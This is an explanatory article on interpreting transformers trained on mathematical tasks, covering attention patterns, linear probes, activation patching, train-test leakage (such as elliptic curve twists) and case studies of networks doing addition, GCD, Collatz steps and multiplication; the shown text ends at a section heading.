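# Interpreting transformers trained on mathematical data with attention analysis, probing and activation patching

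## Where information sits in a transformer, and why mathematical tasks make it testable

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one or, in some versions, classifies the whole sequence. Most current language models are transformers. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are correct, but nobody writes down the procedure the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure by examining the network's internals. Some researchers in this field train a transformer on a mathematical problem such as addition, or take a language model that can already add, and look for where the network holds the information needed for the answer.

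Adding 36 and 27 by hand requires a carry. The units 6 and 7 make 13, so the last digit is 3 and a 1 carries over to the tens, which sum to 3+2+1=6. A transformer that completes the prompt "36+27=" with 63 may or may not have computed that carry, and finding out requires knowing what components the network has.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has one token per digit, the example is six tokens long: 3, 6, +, 2, 7, =. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999 (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Convergent Evolution*), so the same prompt is only four tokens long. The digit-by-digit version comes first here because it is easier to follow.

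An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write the update at layer ℓ as one equation:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

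Here h is the residual stream at one position, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another through it, and it does no processing of its own. The stream at each position is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to it, whatever one layer writes stays in place until a later layer writes something that cancels it. A researcher can therefore find a quantity at layer 20 that layer 2 wrote and no component has read since.

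The residual stream at the = position has to yield the first digit of the answer, but it starts out with no trace of the 6 or the 7, which stand at other positions. Attention heads do the moving. Each layer has several, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position i: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weight that position i gives to position j is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

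where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then forms a weighted sum of the value vectors,

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. The formula goes back to the paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a model that predicts the next token, the sum runs only over position i and the positions before it.

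For example, suppose one head at the = position has scores of 3 for the token 6, 3 for the token 7, and 0 for each of the four other tokens, including = itself. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials sum to about 44.2, and the weights are about 0.45 for each of the two units digits and 0.02 for each of the rest. The head therefore copies a roughly even blend of the information at the 6 and the 7. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what content it copies.

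Adding 6 and 7 produces a carry because their sum reaches ten. Adding the digits' vectors in fixed proportions cannot compute this threshold, but the MLP can. It works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (the simplest choice sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

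After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At the = position of the example, the token 6 should get the highest logit. If the carry were lost, 5 would get it instead. The logit difference between 6 and 5 is therefore a sensitive measure of whether the carry reached the answer, because it can change even when the top-scoring token stays the same. The network then appends the 6 to its input and predicts the 3.

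### Three methods and three questions

Attention analysis measures which positions each head reads from. A researcher collects attention weights over many prompts and looks for regularities, such as a head that puts most of its weight on the two units digits when it reads from the = position. The weights don't show what the head copied or whether anything later in the network depended on it.

Probing measures what an outside observer can recover from an activation, the vector that some part of the network produces for a given input. The researcher freezes the network, records activations at one site (say layer 3 at the = position) for many prompts, and fits a linear regression or classifier to predict a chosen quantity, such as the carry. If the predictions are accurate on new prompts, the quantity is decodable at that site.

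Activation patching measures which activations the answer depends on. The researcher runs the network on two prompts and copies an activation from one run, the donor, into the same site in the other, the recipient. For example, the recipient prompt could be 36+27=, which requires a carry, and the donor prompt 36+23=, which does not. Patching a site that supplies the carry to the answer should then change the answer's first digit from 6 to 5.

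Darade and Thorat (2026) distinguish three questions in *Represented Is Not Computed*: whether a model can solve the task, whether it represents the quantities in a known solution, and whether it uses those quantities to produce its answer. Accuracy on problems kept out of training answers the first question, and probes address the second. Answering the third requires intervening in the model and observing its output.

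Correct answers to addition problems don't show that a network computes a carry, and neither does a successful probe for the carry. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a network could in principle answer well by storing the sums, without representing a carry anywhere. If a linear readout can recover the two units digits, such as 6 and 7, from some site in the network, a linear classifier can add them and check whether the total exceeds 9.5. The probe will then find the carry at that site even if the network never computed it.

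A model can also compute a correct intermediate result and still give a wrong answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, which it often gets wrong. They copied part of its activations on such questions into runs on plain addition prompts. For questions the model had answered wrongly, 63% of these interventions made it output the correct sum, which is 30 in the October example (10 + 20). In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back into a month, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

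It is harder to measure how often networks represent information without using it. In Darade and Thorat's base-digit extraction task, where a network reports one digit of a number rewritten in another base, probes recovered intermediate quantities that the tested route to the answer did not transmit. On a larger scale, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined two-digit addition and multiplication in three pretrained language models. They analyzed cells, each a combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. Without preprocessing, 89% of 1,620 cells were decodable. They then also required that the activations form an identifiable geometric shape, that the shape belong to the quantity in question rather than to a related one, and that the output change when they intervened on it. Of the 1,330 cells for which they could judge which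 quantity the shape belonged to, 46 met every condition.

The count shows that most of the interpretive work remains after a probe succeeds, but it does not show that 97% of decodable quantities go unused. A cell could fail on shape or on ownership and still matter for the answer, and shapes that belonged to a related quantity moved the output about as often as the others did.

### What mathematical data offer

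Ordinary language rarely allows such exact tests. Nobody can list the quantities a network must compute to summarize a news story well, so nobody can train a probe for them or predict what a patch should do. Darade and Thorat likewise say that in language and vision generally, the relations that matter for the task are seldom specified precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm.

For addition the target function is known, so every output is plainly right or wrong. The steps of a known method can be written as formulas too. With a₀ and b₀ for the units digits and a₁ and b₁ for the tens, the carry and the tens digit of the sum are

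$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{a_0+b_0}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad s_1 = (a_1+b_1+c) \bmod 10$$

and both are candidate intermediates, quantities that a known algorithm would compute on the way to the answer. A probe can have either as its target, with a correct label for every prompt at no cost. Kumar and colleagues drew up 108 such targets for their two tasks, among them operand digits, carries, partial products and simple properties like parity.

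Mathematical tasks also provide plenty of examples, and sometimes researchers can use every possible one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap round at 113 as hours do on a clock. The task has 113 × 113 possible inputs. They trained on 30% of them and tested on all the rest, so the test score has no sampling error. The supply is more limited in harder mathematics. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, took elliptic curves from a database that held 62,298 of the required kind, a large set but one that can't be extended at will.

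Mathematical tasks suit patching mainly because a researcher can change an input in exactly one respect. Replacing the 7 in 36+27= with a 3 changes only one digit, whereas replacing a word in a sentence tends to disturb grammar, tone and plausibility together. The researcher can also work out all the consequences of the new digit beforehand. Darade and Thorat built donors that each differed from the recipient in only one of the task's three inputs.

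Exact control also lets researchers choose donors for which rival explanations predict different numbers. The donor 36+23= cannot distinguish a site that holds the carry from one that holds the finished tens digit, because patching either kind of site would change the first digit of the answer to 5. With the donor 41+35=, which has no carry and sums to 76, the first digit should be 5 if the site supplies the carry, 7 if it supplies the finished tens digit, and 6 if the answer does not depend on the site.

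The same exactness can make probe results ambiguous. Every intermediate value in arithmetic is a function of the operands, as Kumar and colleagues note, so these values are related and a probe for one may succeed by reading another. In their example, 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits is 21, which fixes both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. Knowing the function also doesn't identify the algorithm, since more than one procedure can give the same answer.

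### Small networks and language models

Researchers do this work on two kinds of network. They train the first kind from scratch on a single task. For example, the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues has one layer, four heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it takes a three-token prompt ending in an equals sign. Researchers can feasibly account for nearly every component of a network this small. They also know exactly what it was trained on and can retrain it from other random starting points, or seeds, to see whether a finding recurs; Konda trained fifty copies. The second kind is the pretrained language model, which is trained on a large body of text and can do arithmetic among many other things. GPT-2-XL, which Zhou and colleagues mainly study, has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody designed how such a model does arithmetic, and researchers can rarely afford to train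 it again.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patched residual streams between three-digit additions in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B and found that the information determining the answer shifts abruptly to the final position. Up to layer 16, overwriting the final position never transferred the donor's answer, while overwriting all the earlier positions transferred it about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, overwriting the final position transferred the answer every time, and overwriting the earlier ones almost never did. Switching off attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or more, because by then the model has finished copying information between positions and the remaining computation happens only at the last token.

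Findings about individual tokens transfer less well between models that tokenize numbers differently. In Llama 3, the number 36 is a single token, so no head can attend to the 6 separately from the 3. If the model uses digits and carries, it has to encode them together in one vector. Findings about which digit a head attends to in a digit-by-digit network therefore have no direct counterpart in Llama 3.

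Some features recur across both kinds of model. The network of Nanda and colleagues represents numbers by sines and cosines, which repeat at fixed intervals. Zhou and colleagues also found periodic features in GPT-2-XL after further training on addition. Some components favoured numbers of about the right size, while others favoured all numbers with the right remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10. For 36+27, the components would favour numbers near 63, odd numbers and numbers ending in 3, which together single out 63. This scheme involves no carrying. Accuracy fell when the researchers filtered these features out of the components that relied on them, so the model was using them.

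But periodic features alone are weak evidence of computation. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, and also in a table of how often each number occurs in the training text.

Whether a network trained from scratch develops the features of a pretrained one depends on details of the task. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on addition from random weights, it showed no sign of the periodic features and was less accurate. Giving it the pretrained token embeddings raised test accuracy to 100%. Fu and colleagues later found that much of this depends on tokenisation. Their networks learned clean periodic features from scratch when the numbers ran to nine digits and spanned several tokens, because predicting each output token is then a problem in arithmetic modulo 1000. When every number fitted into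 one token, as in the earlier experiment, the result varied with the seed and the training method. Findings from a single small network may therefore not generalise.

The algorithm is the least safe finding to carry over from small transformers to language models. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by ordinary addition, even though small transformers do modular addition on a circle and language models represent the months on one. The model computes 6+8=14 with the same mechanism it uses for other sums, built on periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than a circle of twelve, and only then converts 14 into February. Patching activations from the prompt 6+8= into a question about months made the model answer February. Interventions in both directions gave the predicted results, which is strong evidence about this one model, and Feucht and colleagues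 claim no more than that.

Researchers can also deliberately transfer a circuit from one model to another. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes inserting a small, fully verified addition network into a larger untrained one. After training on addition and subtraction together, the combined model reused the addition circuits extensively for both. An ordinary language model has no such part of known origin, and there are still competing accounts of how it does arithmetic, one based on periodic features and another on collections of neuron-level heuristics. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding as an open problem.

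## Preparing the study: competence, data leakage and rival hypotheses

Before studying how a network adds, researchers test whether it can. They measure its accuracy on held-out problems, which it did not see in training. In mathematics, deciding what counts as unseen takes some thought.

### What "held out" should mean

If a researcher randomly splits all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 into training and test sets, 27+36= may land in the training set and 36+27= in the test set. A network that ignores the order of its operands can then answer the second by memorising the first. If 30% of the sums are used for training, about 30% of the test prompts have their reversed version in the training set, so such a network could score about 30% on the test without doing any arithmetic. Keeping both orders of each sum in the same set prevents this.

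A stricter split holds out whole operands, so that 27, say, never appears in training. This is a fair test if the network processes numbers digit by digit, because 2 and 7 appear in other training numbers. But if 27 is a single token, training never adjusts its embedding, so we can't learn anything about the network's arithmetic from a wrong answer.

Darade and Thorat used an intermediate split for base-digit extraction, where each prompt gives a number, a base and a digit position. They set aside 100 of the 1,000 numbers and 5 of the 29 bases, and tested only on prompts that paired a set-aside number with a set-aside base. Training included each of these numbers with other bases and each of these bases with other numbers, so only the pairings were new. Their three networks averaged 99.83% on this test.

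A model can score well on unseen pairs just because they resemble pairs it has seen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) describes a test that rules this out. The network sees a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts the next row. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and Gray never scored the network on one of them during training. Changing any one cell of a pattern flips the answer, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite answer. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour prediction and several related methods must therefore fail. Some transformers still recovered the missing entry. They were predicting four rows in succession, and a wrong value at the hidden pattern caused errors in later values that were scored.

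A clean test set can also overstate competence if easy answers dominate it. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1. A network given numbers in base 211 answered 1 for every true GCD up to 100 and scored 61.3%. In base 10 the score was 84.7%, although the network could produce only 13 of the first 100 GCDs. Charton found these failures with a second test set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. Two-digit addition needs the same precaution because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits produce no carry, so a network that never adds this carry still gets 55% of sums right.

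### Equivalent objects in training and test data

Duplicates can be much harder to spot in more advanced mathematics than in arithmetic, where 27+36 clearly duplicates 36+27. A series of experiments on elliptic curves showed this difficulty.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. For a prime p, we can count the pairs (x, y) of integers from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. For most primes, p minus this count is the curve's trace of Frobenius, written a_p. The equation above has 8 such pairs for p = 5, so a₅ = 5 − 8 = −3.

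Twisting a curve means multiplying one side of its equation by a fixed number, as in 2y² = x³ + x + 1. This equation has 2 solutions for p = 5, so a₅ is now +3. The sign flips because no square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so values of x that gave two solutions now give none, and vice versa. For p = 7, where 3² leaves remainder 2, the trace does not change. For all but finitely many primes, the traces of a curve and its twist differ at most in sign.

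Babei, Charton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves*, trained transformers to predict one trace of a curve from its other 24 traces at primes below 100. They drew 10,000 test cases at random from a large database. They counted curves with identical traces as one case, which removed exact copies but left twists in the data. The networks did well, and their wrong predictions often had the right absolute value but the wrong sign.

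Babei, Shah and Kebe (2026), in *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius*, then wrote a lookup program without a neural network. To predict a missing a₅, the program finds a twist of the test curve in the training data and reads off its a₅, say −4. To choose the sign, it compares the two curves' signs at other primes and searches the training data for pairs of twists with the same pattern of agreement. If 80 of 100 such pairs have opposite signs at 5, it answers 4. If the training data contain no twist of the curve, it guesses at random, choosing each value with probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

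The table gives the results on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last column is for transformers tested only on curves that have no twist in the training data.

| Missing trace | Transformer | Lookup program | Transformer, no twist in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| a₃ | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| a₉₇ | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

This version of the program received each curve's twist class as an extra input, which the transformers never had. But a second version recognised twists using only the sizes of eight of the traces and scored almost the same, so the transformers' input also contained the necessary information.

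The lookup program's success shows that twists are enough for good predictions, but not that the transformers used them. The last column is better evidence that they did, though it isn't conclusive, because curves without a twist in the database tend to have large conductors (whole numbers that measure a curve's complexity) and may be harder to predict for other reasons. The transformers had also learned something besides twists, since on the same unseen classes they predicted whether the trace was odd or even with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Still, someone looking for number theory inside such a network might mostly find a mechanism for recognising familiar curves. Babei, Shah and Kebe have published a dataset with one representative per twist class to prevent this.

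Preprocessing can create duplicates as well. In another experiment, Babei, Charton and colleagues replaced every trace with its remainder after division by 2. Many different curves then had identical strings of zeros and ones, and more than 80% of the test data also appeared in the training data. They removed the repeats. Researchers therefore have to check for duplicates in the inputs as the network receives them.

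The general remedy is to list the operations that leave the answer unchanged or change it predictably, such as swapping operands or twisting a curve, and to keep all objects connected by these operations on the same side of the train-test split. If the split already exists, a researcher can report accuracy separately for test items with and without a relative in training. Konda did this for elliptic curve ranks and found almost no difference between the groups. A lookup program is worth writing in either case.

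### How much inputs and outputs reveal

Once a network is competent on a clean test, its mistakes are the easiest evidence to obtain about its method. Charton could predict nearly every output of the GCD networks without examining their internals. The base-10 network had in effect learned a list of numbers: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and their products with 5 and 25. For any pair, it output the largest number on the list that divides both. The output was therefore 4 for pairs with a GCD of 12, 5 for a GCD of 15 and 1 for a GCD of 7. In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by each number on the list.

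This rules out the hypothesis that the networks used Euclid's algorithm, the textbook method of dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders, since there would be no reason for a network using it to fail on a GCD of 3. Charton's networks worked more like a sieve. With longer training, some added small primes such as 3 to the list, and the products these made possible.

A network's outputs can also show that its behavior is largely stable even when its accuracy changes sharply. When Charton made all GCDs equally common in training, the accuracy of a base-10 network fell from 81% to 6% between one round of training and the next. The network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for the largest group, which contains the GCDs 1, 3, 7 and 9, had changed from 1 to either 11 or 19.

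In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) applied the approach to a function with two loops. The Collatz rule turns an odd number n into (3n+1)/2 and an even number into n/2. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule k times until the result is even, and then halves k′ times until it is odd again. From 37, the sequence runs 56, 28, 14, 7, so k is 1, k′ is 3 and the answer is 7. From 31, it runs 47, 71, 107, 161, 242, 121, so k is 5, k′ is 1 and the answer is 121.

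Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, but all the networks learned in the same order. They learned inputs with one combination of k and k′ at a time, starting with the short loops, and got almost all other inputs wrong. To classify the errors, Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong prediction by the correct answer and looked at where the ratios clustered.

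In odd bases, the ratio was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two in about 70% of errors. In these cases, the networks had done the right calculation but halved too few times, as if they had stopped at 28 on the way from 37 to 7. The networks made a similar but less exact error in even bases, where the last digit shows whether a number is odd. They had learned that the answer is always odd, so the ratio was close to a power of two but not exact, or they sometimes dropped the final digit.

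Other ratios were near 2/3 or 4/9, often multiplied by a power of two, because the network applied the odd rule too few times. For example, a network that uses k = 3 for 31 gets about 54, roughly 4/9 of 121. In the most accurate bases, most of the few remaining errors were within a few percent of the answer and had the correct first and last digits. On average, the analysis accounted for 97% of errors.

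It leaves the network's internal workings largely unknown. The values of k and k′ depend on the last binary digits of the input. In base 32 these are visible in the last digits of the number, but in an odd base they depend on every digit. Charton and Narayanan write that how the odd-base networks obtain them "remains a mystery". To test whether the networks first convert the number to binary, they trained 108 separate networks on base conversion alone. Only 8 reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 2. Charton and Narayanan regard the hypothesis as refuted, but the Collatz networks need only the last few binary digits, which is a smaller task than a full conversion.

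Outputs also cannot show whether a network represents k anywhere as a number. The network might instead detect a particular binary ending and directly apply a fixed formula for that ending. Both designs would give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

### Writing down rival algorithms

Choosing between such designs requires probes and patches, and these need targets. If a researcher writes down only one algorithm and finds its intermediates by probing, the result looks like confirmation even when another algorithm would have produced the same probe scores. So it is better to start with at least two. For 36+27 there are several plausible ones:

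| Procedure | Candidate intermediates |
|---|---|
| Column addition | units digit 3, carry 1, sum of the tens digits 5 |
| Size and remainders | rough size near 63, remainder 1 on division by 2, remainder 3 on division by 5 and by 10 |
| Stored sums | none, only the identity of the pair |

The units digit of the sum is its remainder on division by 10, so a probe for that digit cannot distinguish between the first two procedures. The carry is more useful because only column addition needs it. Patching the carry should change the tens digit if the network adds in columns, but not if it combines size and remainders.

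The order in which quantities become available can also distinguish algorithms that compute the same things. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked this out for networks that read a series of reshufflings (permutations) of a few objects and predict the final order. They wrote down four algorithms and derived from each what every position should hold after every layer. With eight permutations, the predictions for the last position are:

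| Algorithm | Held at the last position after layer 2 | Full result available |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: combine from left to right, one per layer | the eighth permutation only | after layer 7 |
| Associative: combine neighbouring blocks, doubling their length at each layer | the combined effect of the last four | after layer 3 |
| Parallel: combine everything at once | depends on the circuit | after a fixed number of layers, however long the series |
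| Parity-associative: find the parity first, then combine blocks | the parity of the full result, once computed, and partial information about the last four | once the blocks cover the whole series |

Parity here means whether the overall reshuffling takes an even or odd number of swaps, which is much easier to compute than the final order. A probe for the final order separates the sequential algorithm from the associative one, because its accuracy should rise steadily with depth under the sequential algorithm and double with each layer under the associative one. That probe cannot separate the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, but a probe for parity can if it succeeds at an early layer where the final order is not yet decodable.

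Li and colleagues also derived predictions for patching. They changed the first permutation of a series and then restored activations from the original run. Under the parity-associative algorithm, the result should depend on whether the change altered the parity, so they could compare the two kinds of change. They found that their networks consistently learned either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and found no evidence of the other two.

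For tasks with a closed formula, the first hypothesis comes from the formula. In base-digit extraction, the answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, where N is the number, B the base and D the digit position, so Darade and Thorat took B^D, N/B^D and ⌊N/B^D⌋ as candidate intermediates. Their rival hypothesis was that the token position holding D passes on only D. To test between them, a donor prompt can use a different N but the same B and D. Replacing what the output reads from that token position with its value from the donor prompt should change the answer under the first hypothesis but not under the second.

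A network may also use different procedures for different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares several algorithms, each with its own intermediate variable, as descriptions of how a fine-tuned GPT-2 small performs one arithmetic task. When the researchers required explanations to be highly faithful to the network, assigning different inputs to different algorithms gave a stronger explanation than any single algorithm. It therefore makes sense to record test results for each type of input, such as sums with and without a carry, before averaging them.

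### Several seeds and an untrained copy

Researchers who train their own networks should train several from different seeds, because the random starting point can determine which algorithm a network learns. Li and colleagues call the choice between their two mechanisms "highly stochastic". The seed can also determine whether a network learns the task at all. In Gray's experiment, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the hidden entry after 50 rounds of training. When Gray trained for 220 rounds on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. A researcher who had tried only one short run would probably have concluded that transformers can't do the task.

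Three seeds are a common minimum, but if a mechanism arises in one run out of five, three runs will all lack it about half the time, and ten runs about one time in ten. Researchers also need to repeat the main probes and patches on each seed, because networks with different mechanisms can give the same answers. Konda's fifty networks agreed with one another on at least 98.8% of predictions, but that agreement alone does not show that they share a mechanism.

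The untrained copy has the same architecture and random starting weights but no training. Random weights already mix the inputs in many ways, and a linear probe can sometimes recover its target from the mixture, as Darade and Thorat found. Only the improvement over the untrained copy is therefore evidence of something the network learned. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that follow a permutation from node to node, also uses an untrained model as a control for patching. This model has not learned to compute the answer, so if patching seems to transfer the donor's answer, the measure or the code is probably wrong.

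Saving the weights before the first training step takes almost no effort and gives an exact untrained counterpart to the model trained from each seed. The original starting weights of a pretrained language model are rarely available, so researchers have to use a copy with freshly randomised weights instead.

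## Reading attention patterns

Attention weights are easy to obtain because a transformer computes them on every run. For a prompt of n tokens, each head produces an n-by-n table. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i places on position j. A two-layer network with four heads per layer produces eight such tables per prompt.

### From weights to a hypothesis

One table describes one prompt, so researchers usually average each head's table over hundreds or thousands of prompts. The average makes sense only if each position has the same role in every prompt. When two-digit sums like 36+27= are tokenized one digit at a time, the second token is always the units digit of the first number. If the numbers vary in length, the second token has no fixed role, and the researcher has to line up positions by role (units digit, tens digit, operator) before averaging.

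Attention weights are also easier to interpret when compared with those of a head that spreads its attention evenly. Six positions are visible from the = of 36+27=, so such a head gives each of them 0.17. The four operand digits then receive 0.67 in total, which can look like a preference for digits but only reflects that they are four of the six tokens. The average weight per position is therefore better for comparing classes of positions. In Konda's elliptic curve networks, for instance, where positions stand for primes, this average can be used to compare small primes with large ones.

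Averages can also hide what a head does. Suppose a head in a late layer puts 0.9 of its weight on a units digit when the sum has a carry and 0.9 on a tens digit when it has none. About 45% of sums have a carry, so the average table shows roughly 0.41 on the units digit and 0.50 on the tens digit, as if the head always blended the two. Separate averages for sums with and without a carry would show the switch, as would a plot of the spread across prompts.

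The researcher then repeats the measurement on networks trained from other random seeds. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, and head 1 in one network may have the same function as head 3 in another, so the researcher has to match heads by their attention patterns before comparing them.

An attention pattern that passes these checks suggests how information moves through the model. For example, a head in layer 1 might copy both units digits to the = position, where layer 2 might use them to compute the carry. The attention weights support only the claim about copying, so other methods have to test whether layer 2 uses the digits to compute the carry.

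### A multiplication network with a readable tree

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used this approach extensively in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studying small transformers they had trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. The networks all had two layers with four heads each, learned from 80,800 examples and wrote every number with its units digit first, but they were trained in different ways.

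The standard network was trained only on problems and answers. It got under 1% of products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. Neither longer training nor a larger network with 12 layers and 8 heads helped. The successful network was trained with implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples also contained the worked steps of long multiplication, placed between the problem and the answer. Each round of training then removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. This network reached 100% accuracy without outputting any steps.

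To see what it had to compute, let a₀ to a₃ be the digits of the first number from the units upward, b₀ to b₃ those of the second, and c₀ to c₇ those of the product. Long multiplication adds up, for each column k, all the digit products that belong there, plus the carry r from the column before:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

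Bai and colleagues call ĉ a running sum. It determines both the answer digit and the next carry. One of their examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The third answer digit from the right, c₂, comes from the products 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, which total 18. The previous column carries 1, so the running sum is 19, and the network should write 9 and carry 1.

c₂ is hard to compute because it depends on six operand digits at six different positions, and on which of them belong together. The attention tables, averaged over 1,000 held-out problems, suggest that the successful network reads the digits in pairs and stores the results long before it needs them. At positions throughout the prompt, once digits of both numbers are in view, each layer 1 head reads from just one digit of each number. When the network is about to write c₂, two heads in layer 2 read from a few of these storage positions. Head 3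 reads from b₀, b₂ and c₁, and head 4 reads from b₃, c₀ and a # symbol that separates the problem from the answer.

The table shows what layer 1 had collected at three of these positions.

| Storage position | Digits that heads 1 and 2 of layer 1 read there | Products available | In 8331 × 5015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | a₂b₀ | 3×5 = 15 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁ (head 1), a₀ and b₂ (head 2) | a₁b₁, a₀b₂ | 3×1 = 3, 1×0 = 0 |
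| c₀ | a₁ and b₀ (head 1), a₀ and b₁ (head 2) | a₁b₀, a₀b₁ | 3×5 = 15, 1×1 = 1 |

The first two rows give the three products of column 2, and the third gives the products that contribute to the carry. The connections form a tree, with the answer digit at the root, the storage positions as branches and the operand digits as leaves. Bai and colleagues report that such trees can be reconstructed for all eight answer digits. This tree does not fully account for the product a₀b₀, which also affects the carry. The researchers suggest two possible routes for it and note that it matters less than the other products.

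The tree shows which digits meet, but not where the network multiplies them. A head that gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to another outputs

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where A and B are the vectors it copies for the two digits. This is a weighted sum. When Bai and colleagues projected such outputs into three dimensions, they found a cluster for each value of one digit and, inside each cluster, a smaller copy of the same arrangement for the other digit. The output therefore identifies the pair, say 3 and 5, but some nonlinear step still has to turn the pair into 15.

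Three further experiments support the account. In the first, Bai and colleagues replaced one operand digit at random and measured how much the logits of each answer digit changed, using 1,000 samples for each pair of operand and answer digits. In the successful network, the changes followed the arithmetic, in which a digit aᵢ or bᵢ can affect only column i and later ones, and each column depends most on its own products. The standard network lacked some of the links between early operand digits and the middle digits of the answer.

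This result adds little about the successful network, because a network that always gives the right product must respond correctly to its operands. It is more useful for the failing network, because it locates the failure. That location matches the training curves, in which the standard network learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, and never learned c₃ to c₆.

They also trained linear probes for the running sum on the layer 2 activations between the attention heads and the MLP. The probes' average error for ĉ₂ to ĉ₆ was much smaller in the successful network than in the standard one. The running sum can therefore be decoded in the successful network at the point where the tree should have made it available.

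The last experiment repaired the failing network. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in layer 2, and trained the network to make these readouts equal the running sum as well as to produce the right digits. The additional term in the training objective, or auxiliary loss, was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

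where z is the readout of head h when the network predicts digit k. With this addition, the same two-layer architecture reached 99% accuracy and never needed worked steps. It learned the outer digits first and c₅ last.

This is good evidence that the standard network fails because it doesn't find the running sum by itself, but weaker evidence for the tree. The repaired network has a similar tree, but one of its layer 2 heads also reads from all the necessary digits at once, so at least two arrangements of attention can support nearly perfect multiplication. Bai and colleagues also did not intervene on the tree. If the network relies on it, blocking the attention connection to b₀ should corrupt c₂ in a predictable way.

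*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also disputes their explanation of the failure. It argues that multiplication has no inherent need to connect distant positions, and that the need arises from writing the digits in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This objection concerns why multiplication is hard for transformers. A transformer that receives its digits in a line still has to combine digits from distant positions, so the tree remains a reasonable hypothesis about how this one does it.

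### Why a weight is not a contribution

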